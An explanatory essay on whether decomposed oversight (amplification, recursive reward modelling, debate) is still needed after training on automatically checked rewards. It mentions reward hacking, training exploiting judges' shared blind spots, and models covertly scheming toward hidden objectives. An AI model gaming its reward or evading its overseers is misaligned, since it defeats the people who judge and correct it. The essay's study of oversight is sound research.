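# Where decomposed oversight is still needed after training on automatically checked rewards

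## Automatic checkers and decomposed overseers

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score now usually comes from a checker, a computer program that compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training on a checker's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For most other work, the score comes from a judge, a person or another language model that reads the output and assesses it.

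A model may come to produce work that its judge cannot assess, such as a proof too long to follow or a report in a field the judge does not know. AI safety researchers call the search for ways around this limit scalable oversight. One of the older proposals is to split the judgement into many small questions that the judge can answer, then combine the answers. An evaluator that works this way, whether it consists of people or of models, is a decomposed overseer. The proposal took shape around 2018, some years before automatic checkers became a main source of reward in mathematics and code. Their success since then raises the question of whether decomposed overseers are still needed.

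### One step of training on a checked reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises RLVR as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. In one example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. The checker, a single line of code, extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the working.

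For code, the checker runs unit tests, which call the model's program with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. Usually the program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Lambert and his co-authors first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. The name they chose instead also covers code, where many different programs can be correct and there is no single right answer to compare them with.

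The adjustment itself needs a little arithmetic. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024); "policy" is the usual word for the model in training. Suppose the policy answers the question about primes eight times and three of the answers end in 77. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, a measure of how far it beat its own group:

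$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. In proportion to these numbers, the update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the three correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the five wrong ones. GRPO keeps the update small in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes any benefit from moving the ratio very far in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same method with the same 0-or-1 reward, so the basic form of the training loop has not changed.

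Because each answer is compared with its group, a rare success counts for more than a common one. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65; if seven had been right, each would have earned only +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal in that step. The method therefore depends on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Lambert explains that it also needs many samples per question, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first reasoning models trained this way, describes a run of 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. More than five million answers were scored without a person having to judge any of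 them.

However, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a response that reached 77 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no errors. *DeepSeekMath* calls this outcome supervision and compares it with process supervision, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps from that token on. DeepSeek got better results with step scores in 2024 but did not use them a year later.

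### Process, outcomes and factored cognition

Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning for open-ended reasoning, gave the same pair of terms a wider meaning. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), to supervise outcomes is to optimise a system by how well its results score, and to supervise process is to judge it by whether each piece of the work is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work although they had no record of similar launches to go by, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. That is trust in a process. An AI adviser on business decisions could learn either way. Its developers might reward it for decisions that later made money, or they might train it on decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves beforehand. (*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* records a newer name for supervision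 of this kind: MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".)

Ought preferred supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes, for two reasons. First, some outcomes arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. For example, a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years can't be scored until those years have passed. Second, whatever measure of outcomes developers choose, a capable system may learn to raise it without achieving what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

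Supervising the process of a long task requires breaking it into short tasks that make sense on their own. Ought calls this factored cognition, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. You could answer many more if, during those minutes, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own but running so fast that its reply came back immediately. If every copy also had 100 assistants, the second layer alone would have 10,000 workers, each working for at most 15 minutes.

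It is still unknown whether such a tree could answer any question put to it. Ought's example of a question that one person couldn't answer in fifteen minutes comes from supersymmetry, a topic in theoretical physics. It is far from obvious that 10,000 people who have never heard of the subject, each working on a fragment, would do better. The practical appeal of the idea is that small tasks yield training data. Developers can record how people carry out the tasks, train a model to imitate those people, and then replace the assistants with the model. Repeating this process gives iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

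### Solving a task and judging it

Decomposition can be a way to do a task or a way to judge the result, and much of the writing on factored cognition switches between the two. Ought's example of a literature review shows the difference. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A system that solves the problem by decomposition clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one studied people similar to this person and whether it was a randomised trial, discards the papers that fail, and summarises the rest. Each of these steps is done and supervised separately.

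An end-to-end model is not made to divide the work this way and learns to produce the whole review by whatever method earns reward. A decomposed overseer can still judge the finished review in parts, using much the same list of questions: did the cited trial take place, did its participants resemble this person, and does the conclusion follow from the studies that pass these checks? The combined verdict can be used as a reward for further training, or by the reader to decide whether to rely on the review.

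Ought tested the overseer's role in a 2020 experiment with human participants and no machine learning. It wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The participants' combined verdicts separated some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones, because an argument for a false claim sometimes contained a step that looked implausible by itself. Owain Evans, introducing the results, presented the experiment as evidence on whether amplification and debate could work. In debate, models argue for and against an output before a weaker judge. The result is modest and film reviews are an easy subject, but the experiment is a clear example of using decomposition only to judge.

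End-to-end models have won at solving tasks because, when the final result can be measured, training can improve on almost any division of labour that people design, as Ought conceded in advance. In *DeepSeek-R1*, training with rewards that did not constrain the reasoning raised a model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training a model end to end for reward can make its work harder to inspect. Ought gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with one component that looks like a model of the world. Training tuned all its components jointly for reward, so that component may not represent the world in a way a person could read. An overseer of an end-to-end model can't assume it will find meaningful parts to examine. It has to divide the work into parts itself, and the question here is whether it can do so usefully.

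### Having a checker and being easy to judge

Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gave a talk whose premise was that developers can train a system only if they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback on its outputs. A program can compute a metric, while feedback depends on how well people judge the output, and a task can have either one without the other.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, supplies the terms used here. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on what meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. This distinction is separate from how well people judge the output. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task because most of us could not write down the rule we use, yet we do it very well. A task is hard to supervise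 when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Scattered errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, but training can exploit a shared blind spot, and the mistakes that survive are then the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Four examples show how the existence of a checker and the quality of human judgement come apart.

| | People judge the output well | People judge the output badly |
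|---|---|---|
| **A checker exists** | A competition answer | A long proof, in a formal language |
| **No checker exists** | A short story | Whether a body of experiments shows a model to be safe |

The competition answer needs little comment: a program can compare it with the official solution, and so can anyone else.

A short story has no automatic checker, but readers can say which of two stories they prefer, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks on which people give a reliable training signal. Developers usually turn such preferences into a reward by training a second model to predict them. DeepSeek built one for general helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses, compared by an earlier language model rather than by people. It used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because it found that longer use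 may lead to reward hacking. The lower left cell therefore has a workable source of reward, but developers can't train against it as heavily as against a checker.

The long proof is harder to place because its row depends on how it is written. Proving a result is a crisp task, since mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid. Errors can still be hard to find, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the mistakes of current models. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every inference mechanically, so checking no longer depends on a reader's stamina. The same argument in ordinary prose has no such checker, so it belongs in the bottom row even though the task is still crisp.

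That leaves the safety judgement, which for Bowkis and colleagues is an overall estimate of the probability that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty, because they can't settle the matter by putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. They then have to decide how much evidence each result provides about scheming.

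Experts disagree even on smaller judgements in this field. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals. It estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, even though it had looked for cases on which people agree. This disagreement shows that the task is fuzzy, but not that the majority is wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis and colleagues support that stronger claim partly with examples from the history of science, such as the nineteenth-century physicists who accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, without good evidence. Later experiments corrected that error, but an overconfident safety assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

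There are three positions on what this means for decomposed oversight. The first is that checkers have made it redundant, because they provide a good enough reward in mathematics and code, and the skill models learn there will carry over to other work. The second is that it is still needed wherever no checker exists, because a judge who cannot assess a whole piece of work can often assess its parts. The third, which is close to the view of Bowkis and colleagues, is that it fails on the tasks that need it most, because some of the parts require the same unreliable judgement as the whole, and nobody has a sound method for combining answers whose errors are correlated.

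## The case that automatic checkers have made decomposition redundant

Developers successfully used decomposed judgement in mathematics before they had trained reasoning models on checked answers at any scale. The case that automatic checkers have made decomposition redundant rests largely on why they later stopped. They had used a process reward model, which judges a solution by scoring each step. The alternative, an outcome reward model, learns only from whether final answers are right and gives each solution a single score.

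### Step scores and final answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems that a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of its correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, according to human annotators.

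The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The outcome-based version started with only five worked solutions. In each of several rounds, it made 96 attempts at each problem, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that ended in the right number.

When each model answered by majority vote over its attempts, the final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcomes. Outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question, while imitation needed hundreds. The trace error rates differed more, at 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for outcomes. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained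 model got the correct total of 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace figures are noisy, though. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a step, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

Much of this gap closed without any step labels. Using an outcome reward model to choose among the attempts reduced the trace error to 12.4%, and also using it as the training reward reduced the error to 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Uesato and colleagues think the reward model had learned to judge steps, because its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They recommended rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and supervising the process elsewhere. Supporters of the first position can accept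 that advice, since they think mathematics and code now have such a measure.

OpenAI's experiment the following year gave much clearer evidence for step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People marked the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which gave about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a process reward model to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 0.60.

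Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model by having a fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and letting the reward model pick one. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 attempts to choose from, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a plain majority vote 61.3%. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on identical data with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. They attribute DeepMind's near-tie to scale, arguing that a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels and that the advantage appears as step labels accumulate.

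However, Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model needs to be more reliable for training than for choosing among finished solutions. If it overrates some kind of bad solution, selection suffers only when the fixed model happens to write one, whereas training on the score makes the model write more of them.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping the step scores that had worked for DeepSeek in 2024. First, general reasoning doesn't come in clearly marked steps. Second, even with marked steps, it is hard to decide whether each one is right, because models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model supplies the score, and retraining that model takes computation and complicates the whole process.

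DeepSeek did find process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which agrees with OpenAI's result. It also warned readers not to conclude from its failure that step scores can't work. It had similar trouble with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek used it to divide an answer into parts and explore different continuations of each. Text allows far more continuations than a Go board, and DeepSeek could not train a model to predict well enough which partial answers were promising.

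Other developers have had mixed results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports many attempts to split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags and score the pieces with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, or with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of them helped at any of three model sizes, and a score that looked plausible for linear algebra was useless for logical inference. *VeriGate* (2026) is more favourable. It says that process reward models help a policy learn which steps mattered, and that the danger lies in using their scores as the main reward.

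Another argument is that step scores would interfere with learning. During training on final answers, DeepSeek's model began to write longer solutions in which it stopped, reconsidered and tried another approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this behaviour would not have emerged if a reward for every step had constrained the reasoning too tightly. The argument is plausible for a score like OpenAI's, which multiplies the scores of a solution's steps, because one wrong step lowers the result even if the next step corrects the mistake.

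DeepSeek's results without step scores were good enough that it decided against using them. R1-Zero, in the table below, learned only from rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. R1, the finished model, also learned from written examples and preference-based rewards.

| Benchmark | Scored by | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Matching the answer | 77.9% | 79.8% |
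| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Matching the answer | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | Running tests | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | Running tests | 80th percentile | 96th percentile |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Running tests | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | A language model's judgement | 53.6% | 92.3% |

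Checkers scored every benchmark here except ArenaHard. The figures are from January 2025, and newer models have since scored higher. OpenAI had tested its reward models on the 500 problems in MATH-500. R1-Zero, trained without step labels, solved 95.9% of them in single attempts. OpenAI's system had reached 78.2% by choosing from as many as 1,860 attempts per problem. The two systems started from very different base models, so the difference can't all be due to the reward. Still, it helps explain why developers lost interest in paying for step labels.

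### Whether answer rewards improve the reasoning

The remaining concern is the trace errors that worried Uesato and colleagues. If a checker rewards any correct answer regardless of the reasoning behind it, a model may get better at reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this training instead encourages correct reasoning, provided the model starts with some ability to reason.

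A checker that scores only final answers can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning is usually right more often. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and that 30% of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.34, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. Under GRPO, a sound attempt gets an average advantage of about +1.18 and an unsound one about −0.51. Lucky guesses still earn reward, but over many attempts the update favours sound reasoning. The effect shrinks as guessing gets easier, and it disappears if unsound reasoning is right as often as sound reasoning.

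Earlier researchers compared models trained on automatically checked answers with the same models before that training. They gave each model many attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt reached the right answer. With enough attempts the original models caught up, so the researchers concluded that the training only made existing abilities easier to draw out. Wen and colleagues suspected that the original models were guessing, so they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its original on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

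The evidence is limited because a language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand. The advantage was also smaller on easier problem sets, and there was no advantage on a set with many physics questions and free-form answers. But the result weakens the best argument for step scores in mathematics, which is that answer checking must produce bad reasoning.

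### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states the general principle behind this record. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can see quickly whether the site works. Verifier's law is the claim that AI becomes easier to train for a task the easier the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

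1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

In one problem from MATH, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. Everyone agrees that the answer is 14. A program can compare a response with 14 almost instantly, and can check thousands of responses at once. Noise is low but not zero, since a faulty derivation can also end in 14, but training tolerates some noise like this. Only the fifth condition fails, because an answer is either right or wrong. Wei's remedy is to average the result over many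 examples, and GRPO does something similar with its groups of attempts.

Ought's example of a literature review, on whether a particular person would benefit from iron supplements, fits the conditions much less well than the fraction problem. Whether a cited trial took place is a matter of fact, but experts may disagree about how much weight it deserves. Checking the review properly means reading the papers, which takes hours, and checking a thousand reviews takes a thousand times as long unless a language model does the reading. A quick reader may also prefer a fluent review to an accurate one, so the noise is high. The review does better than the fraction problem only on the fifth condition, because readers can say that one review is better than another, though they may not all rank the reviews the same way.

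Wei's most useful point for the first position is that people can change these conditions by doing work in advance that makes a task easier to check. An answer key does this for competition problems, and a test suite with good coverage does it for programs that would be tedious to read. Preparation may help only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up marking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it may omit a correct answer.

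The review of iron supplements is similar to the footballers example. An expert could list the relevant trials, their sizes and their results beforehand, and a program could then count how many of them a review found and check whether it reported the figures correctly. But the program couldn't check whether the advice to the reader was sound. To prepare even this partial check, the expert would have to divide the review into separate questions, which is what a decomposed overseer does. So some of the growth in checkable tasks may depend on decomposition.

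DeepSeek's experience fits the condition that checks must be fast. The company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area.

Wei also supports the law with the history of benchmarks: most are easy to verify, and AI has solved them so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Wei says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. If nearly all well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, nearly all solved ones will be too, whatever AI can do elsewhere. His example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, is more persuasive because the system produced new mathematical results. A typical problem for it is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. Wei expects that within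 a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

### A modest claim and an ambitious one

The modest version of this case is that decomposed judgement adds nothing to training where a checker exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes this claim about process reward models, which it calls unnecessary in mathematics and code because those domains are verifiable. It adds that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

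DeepSeek's results support the modest claim, with one amendment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to process reward models because they make the scoring of steps opaque and open to gaming, problems that checkers had removed from the scoring of answers. Yet its own method also scores individual steps. The model builds programs from components that declare their input and output types, and a program checks each component against its declaration. Training on checked rewards has therefore displaced learned judgement of steps, but dividing the work can still be useful when a program can check the pieces. The modest claim also covers only what the checker measures, which is why Uesato and colleagues asked for a measure that was complete as well as reliable.

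The ambitious claim is that eventually no other tasks will need decomposed judgement either. People could find ways to make more tasks checkable, as Wei's argument about preparation suggests, or models that learn to reason on checkable tasks could also reason well on the rest, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects. DeepSeek made only part of this claim. It predicted that machines would surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate effectively, but called reinforcement learning at scale an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward. It also found that R1-Zero's performance was limited in writing and open-domain question answering, so skill at checkable tasks may not spread to others automatically.

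### When checking is harder than solving

One objection is that checking a solution is sometimes harder than producing it. Anyone can write a one-line program that halts, or finishes running, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Wei himself notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

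Alignment researchers disagree about how much this matters when people delegate work to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, to this question. On his reading, Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable in a deep and general sense. Wentworth cites as counterexamples the ordinary goods in his house, which may have flaws their buyers never noticed.

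One answer is that checking work can be easier than producing it and still be hard. A buyer may miss the flaw in a refrigerator, but building a better refrigerator would be harder still. A judge also doesn't have to rule on every case. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof along with it. This works well against muddled work, but less well against work designed to look obviously fine. A security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but to confirm that a program has none, a judge has to consider everything an attacker might try.

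Defenders of verifier's law can reply more briefly that the law covers only tasks that are easy to verify, so a task that is hard to verify can't be a counterexample. This is correct and enough to support the modest claim. For example, the halting problem doesn't affect a program that compares an answer with 14.

This reply does not support the ambitious claim, because a law about easily checked tasks gives no reason to expect the remaining tasks to become easy to check. Preparation will make some of them easy to check, but it can take as much work as the task itself. Formal verification, for example, can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody first has to write everything the customer wants in a formal language, which may take as long as writing the program. For tasks that nobody can make easy to check with reasonable effort, the ambitious claim depends entirely on skill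 carrying over from the tasks that have checkers.

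## The case for decomposition where no checker exists

The second position is that developers should train on a computed reward where a program can provide a good one, and use a decomposed overseer to judge other tasks. This division dates from the original proposal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. Go has an algorithmic signal, because a program can apply the rules and determine who won. Driving has a human signal, because people can recognise good driving. Designing a transit system has neither, because no single person can take in enough of the system to judge a design reliably, and data on how a design turns out arrive ten years later.

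Christiano and colleagues meant decomposition for tasks like designing a transit system, which have no external measure of quality. If there were one, they wrote, nobody would need to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever worked best. Mathematics with checkable answers has such a measure, as Go does, so the success of answer checking there doesn't count against their proposal.

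Developers could instead train on the remaining tasks using unaided judgement, but this may already be doing harm. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that the main cause of misaligned behaviour in current models is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, developers need better judgement for current models as well as future ones.

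### The proposals of 2018

Three proposals from 2018 share the idea that a judge too weak for a whole task may be strong enough for each part of it. In iterated amplification, a person delegates subquestions to copies of a model, and the model learns from the combined answers. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person still has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth, and the model is supposed to learn such value judgements along with the facts.

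The finished model can answer without working through the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected it to find its own, often more efficient, ways of treating the problem as a whole, so their proposal is compatible with end-to-end models. They tested the proposal on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment couldn't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

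Recursive reward modelling is closer to the decomposed overseer discussed here because it splits only the evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a first model on tasks that people can judge unaided, then using it to help them judge a second model's work on a harder task, and repeating the process for still harder tasks. If the second model writes research papers, the first could check whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the results are new, and whether the text reports them accurately. Each check is narrower than writing the paper, and the method doesn't restrict how the second model writes it.

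The third proposal is debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that the judge doesn't have to see every part of the argument, because the debaters can steer towards the part that decides it. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't count that far, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The debater has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 26, but the true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one figure is wrong. Her opponent points to a wrong one, she divides that half again, and after at most seven divisions she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rejects the total. If she had claimed 25 and counted honestly,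 her opponent would have had no false figure to attack.

The same method works on ranges too large for anyone to count. In theory, perfect debaters could let a judge who can do only quick computations settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof. For arguments in ordinary language, though, the proposal depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiments.

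### When verdicts on parts are enough

The argument works only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and correct verdicts on the parts combine into a correct verdict on the whole. Counting the primes up to 100 meets both conditions. Checking whether 91 is prime is much easier than counting them all, and the total is the sum of the counts for the two halves of the range.

Other tasks are harder to split cleanly, and the proposals differ on how good the decomposition must be. Leike and colleagues wanted it to cover every aspect of the task, because a model in training may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Christiano and colleagues required only that the answers to the subquestions help somewhat. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, their combined answer is still worth learning from.

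The weaker requirement is enough for ranking designs that already exist. Suppose an overseer of transit designs considers cost, speed and reliability but forgets wheelchair access. It may still rank existing designs better than an unaided person would, because most of their designers thought about access. But a model trained on the overseer's verdicts can raise its score by leaving out lifts and spending the money on speed. Training therefore needs something closer to the exhaustive split. Leike and colleagues suggested having one model propose the split and another look for what it omits. They left open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow as each model helps to train the next.

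### Judging a literature review in parts

Ought's question about iron supplements shows how much of this is possible outside a puzzle. Suppose an end-to-end model writes a review for a woman who is often tired and has low iron stores but no anaemia. The review cites 15 trials and recommends supplements. An overseer can split the evaluation into four questions and divide the work on each among a program, a careful reader without medical training, and an expert.

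| | A program | A non-expert | An expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sources exist? | Looks up every reference in a database | Sorts out near matches, such as a misspelt title | Not needed |
| Does each source support the sentence that cites it? | Compares the figures with those in the paper | Reads the results beside the sentence | Judges claims that turn on trial design or statistics |
| Is contrary work missing? | Searches for trials that the review doesn't cite | Picks out those with similar patients and treatments | Decides whether the omissions matter |
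| Does the conclusion follow? | Redoes any arithmetic | Notices advice that goes beyond the people studied | Weighs the trials and applies them to this patient |

The program finds that one of the 15 trials doesn't exist. The non-expert then reads the other papers. According to one sentence in the review, iron halved the participants' fatigue. In the paper, fatigue fell by half among those who took iron, but also by a third among those who took a placebo. A reader who knows what a placebo group is for can catch this error without knowing anything about iron.

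Missing work is harder to find because no sentence in the review points to it, so the overseer has to search independently. Suppose the program returns 40 uncited trials, the non-expert keeps the six with similar participants, and two of those showed no benefit. An expert still has to decide whether the two were large and careful enough to change the advice. The search also can't find unpublished trials, and researchers may be less likely to publish a trial that showed no benefit.

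The last question is still mostly for the expert to answer, but the job is smaller than before because the expert now starts with 14 real trials, a corrected sentence and two omissions, instead of a fluent review and a library.

The verdicts also need to be combined carefully. Suppose the review has 40 cited sentences and the overseer rejects it if any of them fails. If the non-expert wrongly fails 3% of sound sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless review has about a 70% chance of rejection. Allowing three failures would prevent most of these rejections, but a review with three false sentences could then pass, even if the recommendation depends on them. A better rule would be strict about the sentences the conclusion depends on and lenient about the rest, but identifying those sentences requires much of the judgement assigned to the expert in the last row.

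### Oversight as a matter of cost

An expert with a few free days could have checked the whole review alone. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this situation is more typical, although people often describe scalable oversight as a way to judge actions that humans could never understand. In the cases the essay emphasizes, people would understand any given action if they spent long enough on it, but a model takes far too many actions for that. Oversight then only has to give better judgements for the same human time, or equally good ones for less.

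For example, suppose the expert needs eight hours to check a review alone, but only one hour with the program's and non-expert's findings. Four hundred hours of the expert's time would then cover 400 reviews instead of 50. The non-expert's time isn't free, but it is cheaper and easier to find. Developers might instead prefer to keep to 50 reviews and have the expert check each one more deeply. The essay suggests that this option could become more attractive if larger models learn more from each judgement, because developers should then buy fewer, more expensive judgements.

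The speed of oversight matters as well as its cost. An agent may have to wait for somebody to approve a risky action, and training on a model's current behaviour works less well when the verdicts arrive late.

The essay acknowledges limits to this view. An action could be so subtle that judging it would use up a whole project's budget, which would make oversight practically impossible. According to the essay, such cases will probably be rare among the early transformative models that worry its author most, because those models probably won't be much smarter than people. For these models, experiments on decomposition need only show a measurable gain in accuracy or a saving in time, not that people can judge actions they couldn't judge before.

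### Experiments with human judges

In an early experiment, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut novels into passages short enough for a GPT-3 model to read. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People could supervise each level without reading the book, either by writing a summary themselves or by choosing the better of two. The researchers estimated that collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per data point.

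Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average and often read like lists of events.

The whole-book summaries also got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. For example, the model reported a marriage proposal after reading a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage. The parts were easy to judge, but supervisors at the next level compared its output with the lower-level summaries and not with the book, so they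 could approve a faithful summary of a mistake. A detail that becomes important only at the end of a mystery may be lost in the same way.

This experiment split the writing as well as the judging, so it isn't a direct test of an overseer for an end-to-end model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by giving people finished answers to judge. Each answer summarised one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Some answers came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. For each kind, one person looked for flaws alone and another had up to eight criticisms written by a model. These criticisms don't divide the evaluation systematically, but they let the person judge whether a particular complaint is fair, which is easier than working out what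 is wrong with an answer.

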